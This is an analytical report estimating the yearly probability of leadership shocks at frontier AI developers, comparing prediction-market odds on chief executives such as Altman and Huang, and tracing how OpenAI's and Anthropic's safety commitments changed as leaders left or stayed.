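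The leadership changes at Meta's and Alibaba's AI divisions are hard to classify because each could be an unplanned exit or an internal rearrangement. In mid-2025, Meta put its AI work under Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired from the data company Scale AI in a deal worth about $14 billion. The head of Meta's earlier AI group lost the top role but was not publicly dismissed. At Alibaba, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of the Qwen team, reportedly resigned in March 2026, but a more senior executive ran the laboratory.

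### Why AI founders move

Founders leave AI companies unusually often. The founding teams of nine developers in the table are publicly known: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Inflection and Character.AI. Together they had 50 founders, of whom 29 or 30 have left their company's management. OpenAI and xAI account for 19 or 20 of these departures. At the other seven companies, 10 of 27 founders (37%) have left management.

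Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* offers four reasons why AI founders are less attached to their companies than earlier technology founders were:

1. Many are researchers at heart and care more about ideas than about building a business.
2. The leading labs make similar products and pursue the same goal, so joining a competitor feels less like defecting.
3. Starting an AI company is fairly easy, which means founders haven't suffered enough for it to feel bound to it.
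4. Almost every AI company's shares have become valuable, so no single employer can hold people by making them wait for a payout.

Axios adds that founders can now sell some of their shares early through a secondary sale, in which an investor buys existing shares from a founder or employee instead of new ones from the company. Founders normally have a reason to stay because their shares are worth little until an IPO or a takeover, and a secondary sale removes that reason. Axios had earlier suggested that investors write stricter retention terms into their deals, but investors instead gave founders more chances to sell.

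A reason that explains the departures should apply more to companies that lost their founders than to companies that kept them. The first reason, which concerns leaders' research backgrounds, does not fit this pattern. Nearly all of xAI's founders were researchers, but so were most of Anthropic's, and Hassabis and Mensch also came from research. Simo, Lightcap and Dresser, who were among the most prominent people to leave OpenAI in 2026, were business executives.

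Labs' similar goals help explain where people go. Kosic, Zoph, Metz and Weng left young labs for OpenAI, and Tulloch and Gross went to Meta, where they could all keep doing much the same research with more computing power. Anthropic's researchers could move just as easily, but its founders haven't. This may be partly because they had left OpenAI together over how to run a lab, so they didn't see a competitor's goals as interchangeable with their own.

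Starting an AI company is cheap, but staying near the front is extremely expensive. Famous researchers can raise money before they have a product, then discover after a year or two that they need many times as much. That would explain why the founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI went to companies that already owned the computers they needed. It fits xAI less well because xAI had computing power, although critics of its merger with SpaceX thought the merger solved a shortage of capital.

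Money can encourage leaders to leave or to stay. The Next Web reports that Meta has offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years, which is hard for a startup to match. Yet Anthropic's founders, who hold very valuable shares, stayed as those shares rose in value. A stake encourages people to stay if they expect it to keep growing and can't sell all of it. There are no public figures on how much each founder sold before leaving, so nobody can properly test whether secondary share sales cause departures.

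The four reasons explain why it is easy for AI founders to leave, but they explain much less about why some left and others stayed. The table suggests that it also mattered whether the company could pay for its own research and whether the founders trusted the person in charge. Inflection and Adept struggled to pay for their research. xAI probably had more trouble with trust, though with so few companies this is closer to an informed guess than a finding.

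### Totals under a narrow and a wide list

The narrow list contains OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI, each of which has trained models that were at or near the best of their time. Meta is included even though it later fell behind. The wide list contains all sixteen developers. The Chinese developers are only on the wide list, because their best models have usually trailed the leaders by some months, but a looser definition of "near the best" would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen to the narrow list.

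| | Narrow list (5) | Wide list (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years to December 2026 | 36.2 | 84.2 |
| Company-years before a first shock | 32.4 | 67.8 |
| Chief executive exits, forced | 1 | 2 |
| Chief executive exits, voluntary | 0 | 1 |
| Chief executive exits, by absorption | 0 | 3 |
| Chief executive exits, unclear | 1 | 2 |
| Half the founders lost within a year, chief executive still in place | 1 | 2 |
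| **Leadership shocks, without the unclear cases** | **2** | **8** |
| **Leadership shocks, with the unclear cases** | **3** | **10** |

The second row does not count the unclear changes at Meta and Qwen as shocks. If both are counted, the exposure falls to 30.9 company-years on the narrow list and 65.5 on the wide one. Starting Google DeepMind's record in 2023 would remove another 8.3 company-years from each.

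Permanent exits are rarer. Leaving aside the unclear change at Meta, no developer on the narrow list has permanently lost its chief executive, since OpenAI's only forced exit was reversed after five days. Five developers on the wide list have permanently lost theirs: Safe Superintelligence, Stability AI, Inflection, Character.AI and Adept.

All three hiring deals also happened between March and August 2024, when large technology companies were looking for researchers and had just found a fast way to hire them in groups. The deals are therefore better evidence about that period than about an ordinary year.

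The wide list probably makes AI developers look less stable than they are. It includes four companies that fell behind, all of which people remember partly because they lost their chief executives, but it omits companies of similar rank that drew less attention. Cohere, a Canadian developer founded in 2019, alone would add about seven company-years and, as far as is known, no shock.

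## The estimated yearly probability of a leadership shock

The five developers that have trained the strongest AI models each have about a 7% chance of a leadership shock in a given year. For the wider list of sixteen developers, the chance is about 11% each. These figures combine the record of AI developers with the rates researchers have found at startups and public companies. Both estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 2% to 15% for the five developers and 5% to 18% for the sixteen.

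### Combining the AI record with other companies

The developers on the narrow list had two first shocks in 32.4 company-years, a rate of 0.062 a year. Two events are too few for a reliable estimate. One more would have raised the rate by half, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.007 to 0.22, which includes almost every rate found at startups or public companies.

Bayesian statistics can use the larger studies to make the estimate steadier without letting them overwhelm the data on AI developers. It starts with a range of plausible rates based on comparable companies, called the prior, and revises that range using what happened at AI developers. The revised range is called the posterior.

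The prior here is a gamma distribution, a curve that spreads probability over all positive rates. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape. The weight it gives to a rate *h* is proportional to

*h*^(*a* − 1) × exp(−*bh*)

and its mean is *a*/*b*. If events strike at a constant rate *h*, the chance of seeing *k* of them in *N* company-years is proportional to *h*^*k* × exp(−*hN*). Multiplying the two gives

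*h*^(*a* + *k* − 1) × exp(−(*b* + *N*)*h*)

This is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *N* in place of *b*. So the prior works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* events in *b* company-years, and the real events and years add to it.

Setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 20 gives a mean rate of 0.10, which the studies of other companies roughly support. Each year, 11% to 15% of chief executives leave startups that have raised several funding rounds, and about 11% leave large public companies. Some of those exits were planned and would not count as shocks, which is a reason to use a lower number, but the loss of co-founders is a reason to use a higher one. A rate of 0.10 is close to the 11% rate of forced exits at startups and well above the 3% to 7% at public companies.

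The prior counts as 20 company-years of data, a figure based on a judgment about how closely a frontier AI company resembles the companies in those studies. This gives the prior 38% of the weight in the narrow list's estimate and 23% in the wide list's. The prior is still wide, with 95% of its probability between yearly probabilities of 0.012 and 0.28.

After *k* events in *N* company-years, the posterior mean is

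(2 + *k*) / (20 + *N*)

For the narrow list this is (2 + 2) / (20 + 32.4), or 0.076. The probability of a shock within a year is then 1 − exp(−0.076), or about 7%.

### Estimates for three kinds of event

The same calculation works for any chief executive exit and for forced exits. The table below counts each company only until its first event of the type in that row, so the company-years differ slightly between rows. It excludes the unclear changes at Meta and at Alibaba's Qwen team for now.

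| Event | List | Events | Company-years | Posterior mean rate | Yearly probability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any chief executive exit | Narrow | 1 | 33.1 | 0.056 | 5% (1%–13%) |
| Any chief executive exit | Wide | 6 | 69.4 | 0.089 | 9% (4%–15%) |
| Forced exit | Narrow | 1 | 33.1 | 0.056 | 5% (1%–13%) |
| Forced exit | Wide | 2 | 78.4 | 0.041 | 4% (1%–9%) |
| Leadership shock | Narrow | 2 | 32.4 | 0.076 | 7% (2%–15%) |
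| Leadership shock | Wide | 8 | 67.8 | 0.114 | 11% (5%–18%) |

The "any exit" and "forced exit" rows have the same figures on the narrow list because each contains only one event, Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023.

The 4% estimate for forced exits on the wide list is probably too low. It counts only the exits at OpenAI and Stability AI, but money troubles may also have forced out the chief executives who left in the 2024 hiring deals. Counting all three deals as forced exits would raise the estimate to 7%.

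If the prior is sound and the rate is constant, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies within the interval. The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which companies belong on the list or how to classify an exit.

A developer on the narrow list has about a 30% chance of at least one leadership shock in five years and about a 50% chance in ten. These estimates average over the uncertainty in the yearly rate.

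### How much the choices matter

Most of these choices move the estimate for leadership shocks by only a few percentage points:

| Assumptions | Yearly probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list, as above | 7% | 2%–15% |
| Prior mean of 0.05 (1 event in 20 company-years) | 6% | 1%–13% |
| Prior mean of 0.15 (3 events in 20 company-years) | 9% | 3%–18% |
| OpenAI's 2023 crisis not counted | 5% | 1%–12% |
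| Unclear change at Meta counted | 9% | 3%–18% |
| Google DeepMind's record starts in 2023 | 9% | 2%–18% |
| Wide list, as above | 11% | 5%–18% |
| Wide list without the three hiring deals | 7% | 3%–13% |
| Wide list with the unclear changes at Meta and Qwen | 13% | 7%–21% |

The choice of reference class has a modest effect on the estimate. A prior mean of 0.05 is reasonable if AI developers resemble large public companies, where forced exits are rare, and 0.15 is reasonable if they resemble startups in their riskiest years. Tripling the prior mean from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the estimated yearly probability by about three and a half percentage points. Changing the prior's weight has a smaller effect. Doubling it to 4 events in 40 company-years gives 8%, and halving it gives 7%.

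The hiring deals are the only difference between the two lists. They belong in a forecast only if large technology companies will start making such deals again, which is uncertain. The wide list also probably makes AI developers look too unstable. For both reasons, the narrow list is a better guide to the strongest developers, even though it contains less data.

The treatment of November 2023 matters most to readers who care about lasting replacements. The narrow list contains no lasting replacements in 36.2 company-years, apart from the unclear case at Meta. The raw rate would therefore be zero, which is not credible. With the prior, the estimate is 2 / 56.2, or about 3.5% a year, with an interval from under 1% to 9%. Nearly all the information about the size of this risk comes from other kinds of company.

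### What sets AI developers apart

Frontier AI companies differ from ordinary startups in ways that should affect their rate of leadership shocks. Data from other companies suggest how much to adjust the rate for a few of these differences.

The need for capital could raise the estimate. In Broughman and Fried's sample, founders whose companies raised more than the median amount lost the top job at a rate about 20% higher than other founders, assuming both groups of companies took equally long to go public. Raising the prior mean by 20%, from 0.10 to 0.12, moves the narrow list's estimate from 7% to about 8%. The real effect could be quite different, since AI developers raise far more than any company in that sample.

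Voting control might be a reason to lower the estimate, but the difference that Aran and colleagues found is too small to justify an adjustment once takeovers and bankruptcies are excluded. A founder who personally holds a majority of the votes may face a much lower risk, but there are too few such cases to estimate how much lower.

Poor results make a chief executive's exit several times more likely, but a forecaster can't use this without knowing which AI developer will have a bad year. Once a developer has clearly fallen behind, it makes sense to raise the estimated yearly probability of its chief executive leaving to well above 7%.

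Competition for researchers is probably the most distinctive risk at AI developers, but the rate doesn't need to be raised to account for it. The events used to estimate the rate already include the departures at xAI and Thinking Machines, so an increase would count them twice.

No usable data exists on other differences. A board that doesn't answer to investors might be quicker to dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's was, or might protect one from impatient shareholders. Disputes over safety could split a leadership team, and a government could press for a leader's removal. These factors may matter a great deal, but any estimate of their effects would be a guess.

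A company's own record is also evidence. If the 2-in-20 prior describes how much companies differ, then Google DeepMind's 11.9 years without a shock lower its estimated rate to 2 / 31.9, or 0.063, and Anthropic's 5.8 years lower its rate to 0.078. OpenAI, with one shock in 11 years, is at 0.097, and xAI, with one in 3.7 years, is at 0.127. The highest and lowest estimates differ only by a factor of two because none of these companies has existed long enough for its record to move its estimate far from the prior.

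### Several companies over several years

A government that relies on promises from six developers needs to know how likely it is that at least one of them will have a shock. If each has a yearly probability *p*, and what happens at one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *n* companies get through *T* years without a shock is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). The chance of at least one shock is therefore

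1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

| Yearly probability for each company | Six companies, one year | Six companies, three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 60% |
| 7% | 35% | 73% |
| 10% | 47% | 85% |
| 15% | 62% | 95% |

So even if each company is fairly stable, a shock somewhere in the industry within three years is more likely than not.

The formula somewhat overstates the chance of at least one shock because it treats *p* as known. If 7% is too high for one company, it is probably too high for the others. Averaging over the narrow list's whole posterior gives 1 − (52.4 / 70.4)^4, or 69%, for six companies over three years.

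Events that strike several companies at once break the independence assumption more seriously. Imagine that half of a 10% yearly risk comes from something that would cause a shock at all six companies, such as a collapse in funding. There is a 5% chance of that in any year, and each company has a further 5.3% risk of its own. The chance of at least one shock in a year is now

1 − 0.95 × 0.947^6 = 31%

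compared with 47% if the companies were independent. The average number of shocks is still 0.6 a year, but they bunch together. The chance that all six companies have one in the same year rises from one in a million to about 5%.

Leadership shocks at AI companies have sometimes come close together. The three hiring deals happened within six months in 2024, and xAI and Thinking Machines both lost half their founders within a few months of each other in early 2026. In November 2023, the crisis at OpenAI nearly changed the leadership of Anthropic as well, when OpenAI's directors discussed a merger between the two. These cases are too few to measure how closely the companies' risks are linked, so the figures that assume independence are best read as upper estimates of the chance of at least one shock, and as much too low for the chance of several at once.

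### Market prices on Sam Altman

No one has published an estimate for AI developers as a group, so the closest comparison for these figures is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 18 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 18%. Traders use real money on Polymarket and Kalshi and play money on Manifold.

The meaning of a market price depends on the contract's rules. Polymarket's *Which CEOs will be out before 2027?* (2025) pays out on Altman if he stops being OpenAI's chief executive "for any length of time" between November 17, 2025 and the end of 2026, so a repeat of his five-day dismissal or a planned retirement would count. An announcement is enough, even if he would leave much later. Tim Cook's contract in the same group already stood at 100% on May 12, according to BetaPoly's *Which CEOs will be out before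 2027?* (2025), although Cook did not hand over Apple until September 1.

Kalshi's rules, as given in Solflare's *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?*, require the chief executive to change by December 31, 2026, but an interim replacement counts. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is about whether Altman will "continuously" be chief executive until the end of the year, and its creator settles any ambiguity. None of these contracts covers a mass departure of founders, so they should be compared with the rates for any chief executive exit, which are 5% on the narrow list and 11% to 15% at startups.

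Very little money is traded at these prices. By April 27, 364 people had traded about $77,000 on Polymarket's Altman contract, according to Struct's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?*. In the day to May 18, the price rose 3.5 points on $11.89 of trading, according to Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?*. The best offers to buy and sell were five cents apart, so a change that small may mean nothing. On June 6, Accrue's *Which CEOs will be out before 2027?* showed $13 of trading in a day across all the contracts in the group.

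The prices also need converting to yearly probabilities, because a contract bought in August covers less time than one bought in February. The conversion in the last column of the table treats the risk as constant from the date of the price to the end of the year.

| Date in 2026 | Market | Chance that Altman leaves by year-end | Equivalent over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 22 | Manifold | 13% | 15% |
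| March 4 | Kalshi, via Solflare | 20% | 24% |
| April 19 | Manifold | 19% | 26% |
| May 12 | Polymarket, via BetaPoly | 18% | 27% |
| May 18 | Polymarket, via Orrery | 23% | 34% |
| June 6 | Polymarket, via Accrue | 14.5% | 24% |
| June 8 | Kalshi, via Solflare | 16% | 27% |
| June 16 | Manifold | 13% | 23% |
| August 15 | Polymarket | 8% | 20% |

Most of the fall from 18% in May to 8% in August came about because Altman had less of the year left in which to leave. Even if traders' view of the yearly risk had not changed, the price would have dropped to about 11%. The rest of the fall may reflect growing confidence in him. Altman was still chief executive in early December, so the contracts will settle on his having stayed unless he leaves in the last weeks of the year.

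Traders put the yearly probability of Altman leaving far above the base rate. Some of that difference was reasonable, because they knew things about OpenAI that a base rate leaves out. In the spring, for example, Elon Musk was asking a court to remove Altman from his job. The highest price in the table is from the morning of May 18, hours before the jury found against Musk, and by June 6 the price had fallen by more than a third. With so few trades, this is at most weak evidence that the lawsuit had raised the price.

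OpenAI's planned IPO was another reason to expect a change. Rob Toews of Forbes predicted that Altman would step aside in 2026 in favor of someone with experience running a public company, as happened at Uber after Travis Kalanick. He expected a carefully staged handover and thought Fidji Simo was the obvious successor. The probability on Manifold's market *7. Sam Altman will step aside as CEO of OpenAI* was 13% on March 24, with Toews to judge whether the prediction came true. Simo stepped down in July amid a wave of departures, yet by mid-August the price of the contract on Altman's departure had fallen.

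Thin trading may explain some of the rest. Someone who thought in August that the true chance was 3% could bet against an exit at about 92 cents and gain 8 cents per contract by January if no exit occurred. With only a few thousand dollars on offer, a professional would have little reason to make that bet, so a price can stay too high for months.

The odds for other AI leaders varied widely. On June 16, Manifold traders gave Dario Amodei of Anthropic a 95% chance of staying through 2026, equivalent to a 9% yearly risk of leaving. They gave Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence a 79% chance, down from 88% in February, which implies a yearly risk of about 35%, higher than Altman's.

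### Jensen Huang's exit and what it shows about forecasts

The same play-money traders gave Jensen Huang a 97% chance of remaining Nvidia's chief executive continuously through 2026. They were wrong, because he resigned on November 12 and didn't return until November 23. They would probably have been right if they had been predicting only who would be chief executive on December 31.

Traders reacted to the scandal but did not expect Huang to leave as soon as he did, on November 12. On November 9, the day after Nvidia's board opened its investigation, Polymarket's price for an exit announced by the end of the year was 16%, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Kalshi's traders put the chance that he would leave before July 2027 at 33%, and before January 2028 at 52%. Because Polymarket's 16% covered only seven weeks, it implied a yearly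 rate more than twenty times what Manifold's price had implied in June.

Forecasts of what would happen next were no better. On the day Huang resigned, Kalshi's favorite to succeed him was Ian Buck, head of Nvidia's high-performance computing business, at 37% (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite to replace*). Four days later, after reports that Huang was discussing a comeback, the odds of his return by next year stood at 40% (Pringle, 2026, *Nvidia stock teeters again after reports Jensen Huang is already discussing a*).

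By the evening of Sunday, November 22, Polymarket gave Huang only about an 11% chance of being the next chief executive, just behind Buck. NVIDIA had said that it would consider internal and external candidates, and early on Monday Kalshi's traders gave an outsider a 57% chance. Donald Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement on Sunday night, which may be why Polymarket's price for Huang rose to 19%. The price jumped to 97% when the board announced his return on Monday morning. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday*, reports that more than $11 million was traded on this contract, over a hundred times the total for Altman's, but heavy trading doesn't help much when only a few directors know what they are about to do.

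Forecasters similarly failed to anticipate Altman's dismissal in 2023. A Manifold market on his position had been steady since the autumn and collapsed on the day the board fired him, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). Polymarket's traders then put his chance of returning at 10% and, a day later, at 55%, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). In both crises, market prices were little more than a guess at the base rate until the event, then changed with each day's news.

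Huang's exit is only weak evidence that the 97% forecast was too high. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time, so some of them will happen. One exit is three times as likely if the true chance was 9% as it is if the true chance was 3%, which is some reason to suspect that traders underrate such risks. Telling 3% from 9% with any confidence would take about a hundred similar forecasts, enough to expect three exits if the true chance is 3% and nine if it is 9%.

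It also helps to look at the forecasts that nobody wrote about afterward. In June, Manifold's traders gave Huang, Amodei, Altman and Sutskever chances of 97%, 95%, 87% and 79% of staying in their jobs. If those numbers were right and the four cases independent, the chance that at least one would leave was

1 − 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.87 × 0.79 = 37%

One exit among the four was therefore unremarkable. The surprise was that it was Huang, whom traders had considered the safest.

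Any fair test must also fix each forecast's scoring date in advance. The final forecast on Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* was 99%, from 179 people, and he did return. On Polymarket, the price had been as low as 10% while the outcome was still open.

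## What happens to safety commitments when leaders leave

OpenAI loosened two of its main safety promises around the time the people responsible for them left. Anthropic dropped its best-known promise in February 2026 under its original chief executive. How long a promise lasts therefore depends on both whether the company's leaders stay and whether they change their minds.

### How a departure can weaken a promise

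A safety commitment usually has a sponsor, someone senior who argues for it when it competes with products for money, staff or computing power. If the sponsor leaves, the commitment stays on the company's website, but nobody with influence defends it when budgets are set, so the company can neglect it without deciding to abandon it.

A company may also close a team that does its safety work, which can end the research even if most of the researchers stay. Since 2024 OpenAI has closed at least three teams concerned with the long-term risks of AI: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as capable as a person.) Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, told the court in the 2026 Musk trial that OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs at the company. According to The Mendocino Voice,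 she left because she saw none that would let her focus on the same work.

A successor may sincerely disagree with the previous leader about what safety requires. One who thinks testing today's models is more useful than theorizing about future ones will spend more of the same budget on testing, and can do so without breaking a loosely worded promise.

Departures can also strengthen whoever remains, and a chief executive who has survived one attempt at removal has less reason to fear another. When Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

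Safety leaders sometimes resign because the company has already stopped keeping its promise. Anyone who only counts broken promises after departures would then mistake the cause of the departure for its effect. This makes OpenAI's promise of computing power hard to interpret.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, the field of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialized chips.

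OpenAI's promise covered only 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company added capacity. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity then and doubled its capacity every year. By July 2026 it would have 800 units, and the promised 20 would be 2.5% of the total.

OpenAI also gave no schedule for providing the computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The share might also have been 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the computing power arriving in the fourth year.

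Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for more between budget meetings, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

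Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. The account is still credible because several people gave it and Leike made the same complaint publicly. When he resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Five of Kahn's sources said the failed dismissal of Altman made the team's shortage of computing power worse. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work at OpenAI. According to the sources, he was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it more. But another source said the shortages had existed from the beginning.

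Both accounts could be true if the team was short of computing power from the start and the shortage worsened after Sutskever lost his influence. No public allocation figures show how much changed. The period before the dismissal also lasted only four months, and the team was still hiring then, so it may not have needed its full share.

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on their team that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Campbell testified that this happened at the end of 2024, but Kahn and Goldman (2024) both reported it in May. John Schulman, the co-founder who took over the alignment work, left in August. Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left.

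Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike by promising more work on safety, and described an approach that relied mainly on rigorous testing of models under development. OpenAI had created the Superalignment team to prepare for systems that did not yet exist, so its aims had changed as well as its staff.

That summer Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked how OpenAI would meet the 20% promise and, if it would not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. NDTV (2024) reported the company's reply, which came from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and a post by Altman the next day. Both restated the promise, but in different terms from the original:

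| | July 2023 announcement | 2024 letter to senators | Altman's 2024 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | At least 20% of compute "we had secured" | At least 20% of "the computing resources" |
| Period | Four years | Several years | Not given |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligent AI | AI safety | Safety work across the company |

OpenAI also told the senators that it had never meant the promise for a single team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it said the company expected "many teams to contribute". But those teams were supposed to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and the announcement described Superalignment as additional to OpenAI's work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. Under the 2024 wording, the company could count tests of those products toward the promise, even if it would have run them anyway. Altman's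 version also made the amount sound larger, because it no longer mentioned when OpenAI had secured the computing power.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet literally broken the promise and could, in theory, still provide most of the computing power in the final year. As far as is known, it has published no figures that would let outsiders check. Sutskever's loss of influence probably hurt, but the promise's vague wording did at least as much damage, because Leike had no agreed amount to demand.

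### Who has run preparedness and safety at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a clearer written record. First published in December 2023, it sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and which safeguards it requires before release. The people in charge of this work and of OpenAI's wider safety teams have changed often, but the document has changed much less:

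| Date | Change of leaders | Change to the written framework |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry moved from preparedness to research on AI reasoning; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him | None |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng left; Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems | None |
| March 2025 | Candela moved to healthcare work; a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal took charge of safety governance | Second version published in April |
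| Early 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic as head of preparedness | None known |
| July 2026 | Agarwal and Heidecke left; Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems | None known |

The April 2025 version was looser in some respects. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had trained further to be good at dangerous tasks, such as work with biological agents. These tests help show what someone could do by adapting a model for harm. The April 2025 version weakened that promise, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main categories of catastrophic risk, and gave itself room to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

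Candela changed jobs a few weeks before these changes, but the move may not have caused them. According to OpenAI, Candela had been closely involved in preparing the second version before moving. The job change and the revision may both have come from the same reorganization. The second version also improved on the first by explaining in more detail who makes safety decisions.

A company can also follow its written rules less carefully without changing them, and a count of revisions to its framework would not show this. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Earlier that year it had released a research tool called Deep Research weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, even though OpenAI classed the tool as a frontier model in that report.

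OpenAI reorganized its safety staff again in 2026. It closed the Mission Alignment team in February, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July, four days before news of Heidecke's departure, according to Gizmodo (2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left, after less than a year.

OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

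Merging a safety team into a wider research group can have benefits, because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may find problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. Holmes considered whether such a merger could be beneficial in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, after OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research group in 2024, but thought critics had good reason for doubt. The danger is that the executive responsible for research progress also supervises the people who might need to slow it down.

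Outsiders disagree about which teams still exist. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI may have moved some of the team's work elsewhere, in which case both accounts are partly right. Scandinaro, OpenAI's new safety executive, had come from a safety job at Anthropic only months earlier (Techyes, 2026, *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*).

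### Anthropic changed its promise without changing its leaders

Anthropic promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it dropped the commitments to pause that applied regardless of what its competitors did. Dario Amodei was chief executive throughout, and there was no sign of an exodus of founders.

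Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of AI development and the world might be less safe. It pointed out that governments had been slow to act and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also said that a single company might not be able to implement some of the old policy's strictest safeguards. Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. It said it would still delay development in some circumstances, such as when it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

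Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but it already had competitors when it promised to do so in 2023, and such a promise matters only when others keep going. The original policy let the company loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe. The competition Anthropic described in 2026 was much closer to what people would have expected in 2023 than to such an emergency.

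Anthropic handled this change better than OpenAI handled its computing promise. Anthropic announced a new policy and gave its reasons, so outsiders knew what it had stopped promising and when. OpenAI maintained that its promise had not changed. Withdrawing a promise openly still removes a safeguard, but it lets governments know to stop relying on it.

Anthropic's decision also suggests that stable leadership is not enough to protect safety commitments, since the promise ended without anyone having to leave. Founders may even find it easier to withdraw a promise they made than a newcomer would, because employees trust their reasons, though this is speculation.

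### Separating the two risks

A simple formula can combine the risk of a leadership change with the risk that a company drops a promise anyway. Let λ be the yearly rate of leadership changes, *q* the chance that any one of them ends the promise, and μ the yearly rate at which promises end for other reasons. Changes that end the promise then occur at a rate of λ*q*. If the rates are constant and the two risks independent, the chance that the promise survives for *T* years is

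*S*(*T*) = exp(−(λ*q* + μ)*T*)

For example, if λ = 0.10, *q* = 0.5 and μ = 0.10, the combined rate is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.15 a year. The chance of survival over five years is then exp(−0.75), or 47%. Without any leadership risk, it would be exp(−0.5), or 61%.

The next table changes the inputs, all of which are illustrative:

| Assumptions | λ | *q* | μ | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
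| As above | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 47% |
| No leadership changes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 61% |
| Promises end only after leadership changes | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 78% |
| Every leadership change ends the promise | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 37% |
| Other endings half as common | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 61% |
| Other endings twice as common | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 29% |

With these inputs, leadership changes cause only a third of the cases in which a company drops its safety promise. Halving the risk from all other causes would therefore help as much as preventing leadership changes entirely.

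Of the three inputs, only λ has much evidence behind it. The five developers with the strongest models have an estimated 7% yearly chance of a leadership shock, somewhat below the illustration's rate. That estimate may be slightly too low because it is based on Demis Hassabis still being chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Fortune (2026) reported on August 11 that he was stepping down that week. If he did leave, and the exit was unplanned, the estimate rises to about 9%.

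However, the people who lead safety work may matter more than the chief executive, and λ will be far higher if it counts changes among them. If a head of safety stays for two years on average, λ is 0.5, and with the illustration's other inputs the chance of a promise surviving five years falls to 17%.

But *q* may be lower for these changes. At OpenAI, a revision of the written framework closely followed one of the five changes in the earlier table. That suggests *q* = 0.2, which would raise five-year survival back to 37%. But with five cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from about 0.01 to 0.72. The revision also weakened some promises without ending the framework, and the formula cannot represent such a partial change.

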